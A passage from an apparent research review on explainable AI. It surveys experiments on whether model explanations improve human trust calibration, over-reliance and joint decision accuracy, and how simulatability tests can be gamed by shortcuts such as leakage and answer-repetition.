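Explanation A raises trust in both models by 15 points and doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Explanation B triples the difference in trust between them, although it lowers average trust from 55 to 50. Researchers who tested only the good model would conclude that A is the better explanation, because it raises trust in that model by 15 points and B raises it by only 5.

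The same calculation works for good and bad outputs of a single model. The model's output for Apartment 12 was bad, and people who could see the coefficients reacted to it less than people with a black box. For that apartment, showing the coefficients made people worse at matching their reliance to the output's quality.

### Evidence about whether the model is right

People can also learn how much to rely on a model by seeing how its predictions turn out. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared such feedback with explanations in two preregistered experiments with 1,511 participants. Participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own.

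Some participants saw a chart of the features that mattered most to the model overall, some saw a LIME explanation of each individual estimate, and some saw no explanation. Half of each group were also told after each couple whether the two had matched. The AI was right on about 79% of new cases.

| Effect on the weight of advice, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
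|---|---|---|
| Learning the outcomes | 0.16 to 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Explanation of the model overall | 0.01 to 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.26 |
| Explanation of each estimate | 0.00 to 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.30 |

Ahn and colleagues concluded that explanations did not robustly improve trust. Only one of the four intervals for explanations excludes zero, and the result depended on how they handled cases in which the person and the AI nearly agreed from the start. But all four midpoints are positive, between 0.09 and 0.15. A small effect, roughly half that of learning the outcomes, fits the data better than no effect.

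A rise in trust after people see outcomes is easier to justify than one that follows a change of display, because outcomes are evidence about a model's accuracy. But twelve outcomes are not much evidence. If a model is right 79% of the time, its observed accuracy over twelve outcomes will typically miss the true figure by about 12 percentage points.

Participants also used the outcomes badly. Feedback raised the share of revisions that went beyond the AI's estimate from 8.5% to 21.3%. Someone who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 80% has gone beyond it, with a weight of advice of 2. Feedback also raised the share of revisions that moved away from the AI's estimate, from 3.2% to 6.6%. People were especially likely to move away after they had followed the AI on an earlier couple and done worse as a result, although one miss is weak evidence about a model that is right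 four times out of five.

So a higher average weight of advice did not mean that people used the AI much better. Feedback made their final estimates more accurate in the first experiment, but the gain in the second was smaller and could have been due to chance. Explanations did not detectably improve accuracy in either experiment.

Ahn and colleagues did not ask people to predict the AI's estimates, so their results do not show whether people who understood the AI better trusted it more. When asked, nobody reported any difficulty understanding the information, but explanations still did little to improve reliance.

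Telling people about a model's weaknesses in advance has not clearly helped either. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment in which 418 British adults judged an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma risk score, a score for how reliable the AI was on that image, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the assessment. One group had learned beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result.

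This warning affected people's ratings of individual assessments, compared with the group that received the least information, but had no reliable effect on a trust questionnaire at the end. Ventura and colleagues describe the differences as inconsistent, and people's trust did not move closer to the AI's real performance over the 15 cases.

The researchers stress that the cases people happened to see mattered more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI's accuracy differed between sets. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust ratings were from the AI's performance, while the introduction explained another 3%. Much of this difference comes from the measure itself. Even if everyone had given the same rating, its distance from the AI's performance would have differed between sets because the performance did. The set and the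 introduction mattered almost equally for the ratings themselves, with the set explaining 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%.

Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and the AI's likely accuracy were also strongly correlated, at 0.87 to 0.93. Researchers who ask people how much they trust a single prediction may therefore mostly be measuring how accurate people think it is.

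An explanation can help people recognise errors if it contains information about them. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, studied questions that take two steps to answer, such as who the mother of a certain company's Texan co-founder is. They split each question into parts (who is the co-founder, and who is his mother?) and had the system answer them separately. The system got 85% of the parts right when its main answer was right, but only 64% when its main answer was wrong.

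Fifty people then judged whether the system's main answers were correct, on a set where exactly half were. They were right 58.2% of the time when they saw only the question and answer, and 63.5% when they also saw the parts of the question and the system's answer to each. Seeing the parts without those answers did not help. The published scores imply that people recognised about 33% of the wrong main answers when they saw only the question and answer, and about 45% when they also saw the parts with their answers. They accepted a little over 80% of the right ones in both cases.

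That gain is modest, but people became more suspicious of wrong answers without becoming more suspicious of right ones. Xie and colleagues didn't ask people to act on the answers or to say how much they trusted the system. Still, the experiment suggests that signs of inconsistency help people more than a description of how the model works does.

### Feeling that one understands a model

The evidence for a link between understanding and trust comes mainly from what people report about both. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, combining 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. It found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218). Explainability is therefore associated with about 4% of the variation in trust, which is the square of the correlation.

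This average correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences that Atf and Lewis found between studies imply that the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about 0 to nearly 0.4. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. The average is therefore weak evidence about whether people relied on the right outputs, and it does not show that people who could predict a model trusted it more.

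Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found a much stronger correlation. They developed a 30-item questionnaire on whether people could simulate an AI agent, see how it worked and use its explanations. One item reads "I am able to follow the agent's decision-making process step-by-step." They gave it to 286 people who had answered multiple-choice questions with the agent's help. Each person saw either one of seven kinds of explanation, all written by the researchers, or no explanation. The agent gave wrong advice on five of the 14 main questions.

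People who rated the agent as more explainable also said they trusted it more (ρ = 0.56), but they were no more likely to follow its advice, whether it was right or wrong. They answered slightly more questions correctly (ρ = 0.15). The questionnaire measures whether people think they could simulate the agent, and nobody tested whether they could.

In Silva and colleagues' study, people who saw how a situation would have to change for the agent to give a different answer rated it as clearly more explainable than people who saw no explanation, at 177 points against 158. Their trust scores were almost the same, at 64.7 and 63.1, though trust should also have risen if feeling that an agent is explainable makes people trust it. With only about 36 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. But the strong correlation between perceived explainability and trust may also come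 from people's general attitudes, since someone who likes the agent will tend to rate it highly on every question.

The most recent evidence supports a causal link better, because the same people gave ratings with and without written explanations. In November 2026, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explained seven models, including one that estimates credit risk and one that finds faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once with a plain-language explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and raised stated trust in the prediction by 0.26 points.

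Truss and colleagues then estimated how much of the rise in trust went through the rise in felt understanding. This kind of calculation, called mediation analysis, splits the total effect into two parts:

total effect on trust = a × b + c′

The text's effect on felt understanding (a) was 0.351, and trust rose by 0.682 for each extra point of felt understanding (b), so the part of the text's effect on trust that went through felt understanding was 0.239. The remaining effect (c′) was 0.016, which is indistinguishable from zero. An earlier run with 63 people and explanations from GPT-4o showed the same pattern.

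The experiment shows that the text raised both ratings, but not that one caused the other, because the researchers could not vary felt understanding separately. Participants might have given higher ratings on both only because they found the text impressive, and the calculation would have come out the same. Each rating also came from a single question.

No one tested what participants had understood, either. When given explanations, Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding, and for high-stakes uses they recommend comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance.

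Some of the added trust may not have come from understanding. The researchers had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to mention improvements in accuracy where available, and its text about the circuit boards said that charts like this one had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. That gave readers a good reason to trust the model more, whether or not they understood how it worked.

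## Do results on prediction tasks carry over to real decisions?

Researchers use prediction as a proxy task because it is cheaper to run and easier to score than real work. This is safe only if the explanations that do best on the proxy task also do best when people make decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* by using the same photographs and nearly the same explanations for both kinds of task.

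### The same meals in two tasks

The participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, looked at 24 photographs of meals. For each one, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the meal's nutrients. It was correct for 18 meals and wrong for six.

Each person who saw explanations got example-based ones for half of the meals and rule-based ones for the other half. Example-based explanations showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, so that people could apply what they knew about each food. Either kind could expose a mistake. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and in another it listed avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

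In the proxy task, 183 people saw the meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 people judged the meals themselves without knowing the fat content. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw only the answers, and 18 had no help from the AI.

| | Example-based | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Simulation accuracy | 64% | 64% |
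| Simulation accuracy when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Stated trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| People who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Stated trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

In the decision task, people caught 15 percentage points more of the AI's mistakes with examples than with ingredient lists. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 26 points. Results from the proxy task did not predict this difference. Stated trust was also misleading. People reported more trust with examples in the proxy task, but more with ingredient lists in the decision task, even though they caught fewer mistakes with them.

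Both tasks support the same conclusion about overall accuracy. In the decision task, accuracy was about 74% with examples and 73% with lists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was small because the examples helped only on the quarter of meals that the AI got wrong, and people did slightly better with the lists on the others.

The simulation scores were also surprisingly low. People in the proxy task averaged 64%, even though they knew the true fat content and could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right. Since nobody made predictions without an explanation, the experiment can't show whether the explanations distracted people or kept them from doing even worse.

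### Why might the two tasks disagree?

Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the difference between the two tasks. People avoid mental effort when they can. Participants had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but in the decision task they were shown the answer and could accept it without studying the explanation.

People in the proxy task rated the ingredient lists as slightly more demanding than the examples (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale). One possible explanation is that people who had to study both kinds preferred the easier examples, while people who were free to skip the explanation skipped the harder lists and went along with the AI. The lists may also have made the AI seem more competent because the lists took more thought to understand.

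Buçinca and colleagues found some support for this when they asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, nine trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. These answers match those from the proxy task, even though the students were making decisions. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made the students pay attention to them.

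But no comparable group did the task in silence, so the students may just have had different preferences from online workers. Many students said that examples made mistakes easier to spot. Yet the students agreed with the AI's mistakes more often when they had examples, while online workers did so less often.

Nobody measured attention directly, and the two online experiments differed in other ways. Only people in the proxy task knew the right answer, which changes what an explanation is useful for. The researchers also paid $2 for the proxy task, which took seven minutes on average, and $5 for the decision task, which took ten.

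Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and report that the main results were significant again, but don't give the new figures. The reversal is so unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The main condition had only 65 participants, all lay people, and each saw just three of the AI's mistakes with each kind of explanation.

The experiments also compared only two kinds of explanation. They show that a proxy task can miss something important about decisions, but not how often this happens. To find that out, researchers would have to rank many explanations on both tasks and see how well the rankings agree.

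### Can a person and a model together beat both?

People did better with explanations in the decision task, but they would have done at least as well by copying the AI's answer every time. They got 46% of the meals right on their own, 68% with the AI's answers, and 74% with answers and explanations, while the AI alone got 75%.

The gain from 68% to 74% is also less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests. The test appears to treat 2,016 answers as independent, although they came from only 84 people, 19 of whom had no explanations.

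Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, also found that people working with a model did worse than the model alone in all the earlier studies they compared. In the apartment-pricing experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, the average error was about $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model, and $200,000 for the model alone. People can raise their accuracy by following a better model more often, without learning when to trust it.

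Bansal and colleagues' standard, complementary performance, is the one that Schemmer and colleagues also use: the pair must beat both the person and the model alone. This is possible if they make different mistakes. If the person is right with probability h and the model with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated, then the chance that at least one of them is right is

a + (1 − a)h

The researchers chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people, to give people a fair chance of meeting the standard. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks, in which they judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In the review tasks, people earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right,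 which they could not do by copying the model.

People with the model's help met the standard in all three tasks. On beer reviews, people got 82% right alone and 89% when they saw the model's answer and its confidence. By the formula, someone who always knew whether to believe the model or themselves would have got about 97%, so explanations had plenty of room to improve on 89%.

Explanations did not clearly improve on the display of confidence in any task. When the most influential words were highlighted as well, people got 88% right. Better explanations made no detectable difference either. One of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases in the reviews by hand, and people did about as well with these as with the highlights produced by LIME.

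On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. For the logic questions, the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, so even a wrong answer came with a plausible case. On the book reviews, however, people shown highlights did about 5% better when the model was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were easy to spot.

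Bansal and colleagues also showed people evidence for the opposite answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) compared three conditions: no AI, an AI's answer, and an AI's answer with an explanation. The 300 participants predicted either whether someone earned a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The explanations were short rules generated by Anchor. After each case, participants were told whether they had been right, so they could learn how reliable the AI was.

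On the income task, where the AI was about 84% accurate, its answers improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not significantly improve them further (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, where the AI was about 69% accurate, people with AI help did not do detectably better than people without it, whether or not they saw explanations. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help did better than the AI itself, 10 without explanations and four with them.

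Alufaisan and colleagues point out that, without the group that saw only the AI's answer, they could easily have credited the explanations with the gain on the income task. An experiment that compares explained advice only with no advice can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

These participants were lay people, but specialists have not clearly done better. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases. The analysts did no better with three popular feature attribution methods, including LIME, than with the model's score alone.

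### When the explanation is a conversation

A fixed explanation may fail because it doesn't answer the question a person has. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether a chatbot could solve this problem. Their 306 participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right seven times out of ten.

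One group saw only the advice, while the others could also explore five kinds of explanation, such as which features mattered most or what would change the decision. They used a dashboard, a scripted chatbot, a scripted chatbot that referred to the features they themselves had relied on, or a chatbot built on GPT-4.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Scripted chat about own reasons | GPT-4 chat |
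|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final answers that matched the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Right first answers kept against wrong advice (RSR) | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

Every form of explanation made people follow the AI more, including when it was wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with the GPT-4 chatbot spent almost three times as long as those who saw only the advice and kept far fewer of their right answers. The RSR figures are rough because each person saw only three pieces of wrong advice, but the differences are large.

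Although their conversations were more flexible, people in the GPT-4 group were also worse at naming the features that most influenced the AI than people in the other three groups given explanations.

According to the paper's abstract, conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was statistically significant. Having any explanation at all had a clearer effect on trust. People with the dashboard or a scripted chatbot found the AI more understandable and predictable than did people who saw only its advice.

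He and colleagues also found that people who felt they understood the AI better, and trusted it more, tended to over-rely on it more. They suggest that the explanations created an "illusion of explanatory depth", where people think they understand something much better than they do. That fits the results, but the correlations alone can't show that feeling knowledgeable caused the over-reliance.

### Well-written explanations that don't help

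Language models can now turn a table of feature scores into clear prose explanations, which researchers often grade for plausibility and coherence. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (May 2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues asked whether high grades mean the explanations are useful.

One study used a model that forecasts a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of its forecasts, using a method that was rated highly for quality in an earlier study. The same two language models then acted as the readers, so the results are at best indirect evidence about people. They made 2,730 judgements, based on 60 weeks of data.

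In four experiments, the readers estimated the size of the forecast's error or predicted how the forecast would change if its inputs changed. Adding explanations changed their accuracy by −2.5 to +4.6 percentage points. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero, but some intervals were wide enough to include a useful gain.

One of these experiments included a placebo, an explanation written for a different week. With no explanation, readers estimated the size of the error correctly 45.0% of the time, and their average confidence was 3.81 on a five-point scale. These figures were 47.9% and 3.95 with the right explanation, and 45.8% and 3.90 with the wrong one. The wrong explanation seems to have raised confidence almost as much as the right one, although the wrong explanation's effect on confidence narrowly missed statistical significance.

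In the fifth experiment, the researchers falsified some of the past readings, making winter consumption too low and summer consumption too high. The forecasts based on these readings were unreliable, and the readers had to flag them. They flagged 30% when they saw no explanation and only 15% when they saw one. The explanations accurately described what the model had done with the false readings, which made the bad forecasts sound reasonable.

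Explanations also made readers more likely to accept good forecasts, from 95% to 98.3%. The odds of calling a forecast reliable roughly tripled for both good and bad forecasts, while d′, the signal-detection measure of sensitivity introduced earlier, stayed at about 1.1. The harm therefore came from readers becoming more willing to accept any forecast, not from a reduced ability to tell good forecasts from bad ones.

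### Answers that are cheap to check

Explanations have improved decisions when they made the model's answer easy to check. The clearest evidence comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests.

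The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so someone who traced it could catch the mistake without solving the maze.

Vasconcelos and colleagues expected people to weigh up the effort. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many will do neither and just accept the answer. If the task is hard and checking is easy, checking becomes the sensible choice. Their results mostly bear this out:

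- **Harder mazes.** The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. It made no detectable difference in the small ones or, contrary to the researchers' prediction, in the medium ones.
- **Harder explanations.** Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation, although they contained the same path.
- **Higher stakes.** People over-relied less when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

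In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but each saw only about three. By the rule for clean records given earlier, zero failures in about 45 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 7%, or higher if some people are generally more careless than others.

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that, in general, explanations help people and models do better together only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare the maze to NP-complete problems, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

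If people could check a model's answers perfectly and without effort, they could accept every right answer and solve the rest themselves. Their accuracy would then reach a + (1 − a)h, as in the earlier formula, if they did as well on the model's mistakes as on other cases. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, even a model that is right only 10% of the time raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%.

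The same kind of explanation can let people check a model's answer in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. Highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the review is positive, because the rest of the review may be negative.

An explanation can still be useful if it exposes a flaw in the model's reasoning, such as diagnosing lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But the diagnosis could be right by luck, so a doctor who rejects the model's reasoning still has to examine the scan herself.

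Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier research by whether the explanation allowed checking:

| | Comparisons | People and model together beat both |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed checking | 5 | 5 |
| Explanation did not allow checking | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, which include two from Bansal and colleagues, people did as well with just the model's answers and confidence.

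The pattern is striking, but it depends on the authors' own judgement of which explanations let people check the system's answers. One of the five successes, a quiz experiment, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues had counted it as falling short of complementary performance because the system could outplay top trivia players. Fok and Weld are co-authors of both papers. The quiz researchers had not reported exactly how well the system did alone on the questions they used.

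The maze studies also suggest that verification has to be easy, not just possible. The written directions gave people everything they needed to catch a mistake, but following them step by step was tedious.

Chen and Talwalkar describe a more practical experiment, modelled on matching submitted papers to reviewers, in which people had to find the document that best fitted a summary. Highlights from popular explanation methods made them more confident but less accurate. They chose better when the passages that resembled the summary were highlighted than when they saw only the model's scores. These highlights showed people the evidence they needed, though they did not explain how the model worked.

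This is a serious problem for simulation as a proxy task. A highlighted path can show someone that the AI is wrong about this maze without helping them predict its answer to the next one, so an explanation that is excellent for decisions might not improve simulation accuracy at all. Fok and Weld add that the explanation doesn't have to be faithful, because a valid path proves that the exit is right however the AI found it.

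Many of the decisions for which people most want explanations can't be checked this way. Two loan applicants with identical files may receive the same prediction, and one may repay while the other defaults. The lender can't work out which applicant will default from any explanation based on the files. The lender can at best rely on whoever is more likely to be right about such applicants, and needs a record of past outcomes to know who that is.

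## Can people score well without understanding the model?

An explanation can help people make decisions without raising their simulation accuracy, which is how often they correctly predict the model's outputs. People may also score well without having learned what the model responds to, because simulation accuracy counts correct predictions regardless of how people made them. A good score is evidence of understanding only if the test rules out easier ways of getting one.

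### Knowing the right answer

The easiest shortcut is to solve the task and assume that the model agrees. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, the person is right with probability h, the model is right with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated. A person who gives their own answer as the prediction will then score

ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

If the model is right 90% of the time and the person 85%, the person will score 78% without any information about the model. The score will be higher if the person and the model find the same questions difficult.

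People seem to assume that models share their judgement, as participants shown a black-box model apparently did when they guessed its price for the apartment with three bathrooms. Hase and Bansal used test inputs half of which the model got wrong, and this guards against the shortcut. With a = 0.5, the formula gives 50% no matter how much the person knows about the subject.

Researchers can also ask participants for both the correct answer and the model's answer, and score the two separately. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, November 2026) reports a pilot study that did this with 33 people. Participants saw bird photographs with explanations of an image classifier's decision. They picked the true species from four candidates and predicted the classifier's choice.

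| Explanation | Named the true species | Predicted the model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (heat map of influential areas) | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT (parts of the photograph matched to learned prototypes) | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer (body parts the model has learned to find) | 25.3% | 33.3% |
| IsoPartFormer (the researchers' own method, which processes each body part separately) | 43.4% | 51.5% |

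Grad-CAM ranks above ProtoViT on the first score and below it on the second. The percentages are consistent with 99 answers per cell, so the first gap is one answer and the second is eight. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The pilot is too small to show which explanation is better, but if researchers had recorded only one score, their ranking would have depended on which one they chose.

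Tomczyk and colleagues also checked how accurately three of these explanations described their models. They removed body parts from the photographs and compared the effect with the importance the explanation gave each part. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer, 0.34 for PDiscoFormer and 0.11 for ProtoViT. Yet people predicted ProtoViT's choices better than PDiscoFormer's. Some models may be easier to predict than others, but people can evidently get a reasonable simulation score without an explanation that correctly identifies what the model used.

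### Explanations that contain the answer

An explanation can also give away the output that people have to predict. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* and estimate that it is very common even in explanations written by people. Their predictor, a small language model called T5, could identify the answer from the explanation alone about 85% of the time on one set of common-sense questions, and about 97% on another set about how two sentences are logically related.

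In one example, the question is what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and the choices are passing out, death or exhaustion. The explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. Anyone who reads this can pick the model's answer, but it does little to help them predict the model's next answer.

Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good reason for an answer usually points to that answer. Their concern is that leakage inflates the score, and they propose a correction:

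1. Have the predictor guess each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together.
2. Count an explanation as leaking if the predictor guessed correctly from the explanation alone.
3. For leaking and non-leaking explanations separately, calculate how much accuracy rises when the predictor sees the explanation as well as the input.
4. Average the two gains, giving them equal weight.

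The result is the leakage-adjusted simulatability score:

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

LAS₀ is the gain in accuracy for non-leaking explanations, and LAS₁ is the gain for leaking ones. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. Accuracy rises from 60% to 90% with those, but falls from 60% to 50% with the other ten. The ordinary gain is 26 points, while the adjusted score is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points.

This correction is only partial because, among leaking explanations, it still compares a predictor that was given the answer with one that was not, so the marathon explanation counts as a complete success. Weighting the leaking and non-leaking groups equally also makes the score depend heavily on a few cases. If 97% of explanations leak, each non-leaking explanation counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. It is safer to explain one set of inputs and test people on another, as Hase and Bansal did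 in their forward test.

### Repeating answers and matching pictures

In counterfactual simulation, the explanation is about the original input, so it can't simply state the model's answer for the altered one. But people can often be right by repeating the model's original answer, because many small changes to the input leave the output the same.

In a hypothetical test, a model keeps its original answer on 80 of 100 altered inputs. One person predicts the original answer every time and so scores 80%. Another tries to work out which changes affect the model's answer.

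| | Always repeats the answer | Predicts the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged outputs predicted correctly | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Changed outputs predicted correctly | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Simulation accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Average of the two success rates | 50% | 75% |

The person who has learned something about the model gets lower simulation accuracy than the person who always predicts that it will repeat its answer. Many of Hong and Roth's participants said they expected GPT-4 to repeat its answer, although their comments don't show how much of their score came from this. Researchers can remove the advantage of predicting a repeated answer by making sure half of the outputs change, or by reporting separate success rates for changed and unchanged outputs.

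Test items can also be so similar to the examples that people can match them by eye. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) found this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, a study of models that produce a picture or a curve from a few numbers, which participants could think of as dials. In one model, each of five dials controlled a single property of a wavy line, such as its slope or the height of its waves. Another model, an autoencoder, learned its own dials, which mixed several properties.

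In one task, participants saw a line and had to say whether a particular dial was set to low, medium or high. They could look at example lines for each setting. The 15 participants on Mechanical Turk were right 65% of the time with the clear dials and 81% with the mixed ones, so the model that was harder to understand scored as more interpretable.

The autoencoder's examples for a setting sometimes looked so alike that participants only had to find the matching group. Some of the clear dials were difficult for a reason unrelated to understanding. For instance, shifting a wave by a full cycle leaves it looking the same, so the lowest and highest settings of that dial were nearly indistinguishable. In a separate session, a participant who had tried to work out what the dials meant found their ideas irrelevant to the task. When the researchers used simple shapes instead of lines, people did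 better with the clear dials, at 75% against 61%, so the score was misleading for lines but not for shapes.

### Language models in place of participants

Language models can take the same shortcuts, and they already know many of the tasks that researchers use. In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reported experiments in which language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers. The texts included film reviews, news articles, short biographies sorted by occupation, and comments sorted by emotion.

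In the main version, the language model received 20 texts and the classifier's outputs for them, with or without explanations, and then predicted the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the 40 texts, so always giving the true class would score about 50%. The researchers tried three kinds of explanation: influential words, reasons written by another language model, and lists of words describing concepts that the classifier had learned.

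Explanations made little difference. The concept lists generally raised the scores of three of the four language models by one to three percentage points, while the written reasons did not reliably raise them. The fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, generally did worse with explanations.

The language models were clearly judging the IMDb film reviews rather than predicting the classifier's output. They gave the true label more than 90% of the time without any examples or explanations, but matched the classifier's output only 45% to 53% of the time, whatever information they received.

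On several other sets of texts, they scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. That score requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, probably because they found the same texts confusing as the classifier did. Choosing inputs so that the model is wrong half the time therefore does not fully remove the advantage of solving the task.

The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference either. When the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, one method listed "teeth" and "dentistry" as evidence for dentist, while another listed "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against it, yet both led to an average score of 71.2%. Explicitly telling the language models to imitate the classifier, even where they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.

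An earlier project had tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that a language model would have to learn from the examples and explanations. The 2026 researchers tested this approach with an empty explanation that only named the class the classifier had chosen. This was no better than no explanation when the real class names were visible, but when they were hidden it beat every genuine method, scoring about two points more than the best of them and 14 points more than no explanation. The language model could learn from it that "Class_0" meant "surgeon", for example, but nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

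The results are a serious problem for using language models to rank explanations of familiar tasks, because a higher score may only mean that an explanation leaks more. They don't show that the language models ignored explanations altogether. All four models were also fairly small and answered without reasoning text, and larger ones may make better use of explanations, as they seem to have done in Mayne and colleagues' experiments.

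The researchers did not test people, who may rely less on such shortcuts when they know little about a task. The researchers recommend including more of the model's mistakes, choosing tasks that the simulator can't already do, and adding an empty explanation as a control. These changes would also improve studies with people. Simulated participants are useful for finding faults in a test before people take it, but Hong and Roth's comparison suggested that they are poor predictors of what people would learn.

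### Feeling that one understands

People may not realise how little they have understood. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and He and colleagues suspected it in their participants.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

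People may overestimate their understanding partly because they treat information they could easily look up as something they already know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that this illusion will grow as AI makes such information easier to get.

According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues found that people felt they understood an AI model after reading its explanations but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. This is a good argument for testing people instead of asking how well they understand.

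*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports that participants in a study by Chromik and colleagues also mistook explanations of single outputs for descriptions of the whole model. Xuan and colleagues' own research, published in September 2026, examines how people make such mistakes.

They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. An applicant called Alex had a score of 31. The participants saw three explanations of it, one at a time:

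- **Contributions:** how much each factor had raised or lowered Alex's score.
- **Smallest changes:** what would have to be different for the score to reach a target.
- **Curves:** how the score would change if one factor rose or fell and the others stayed the same.

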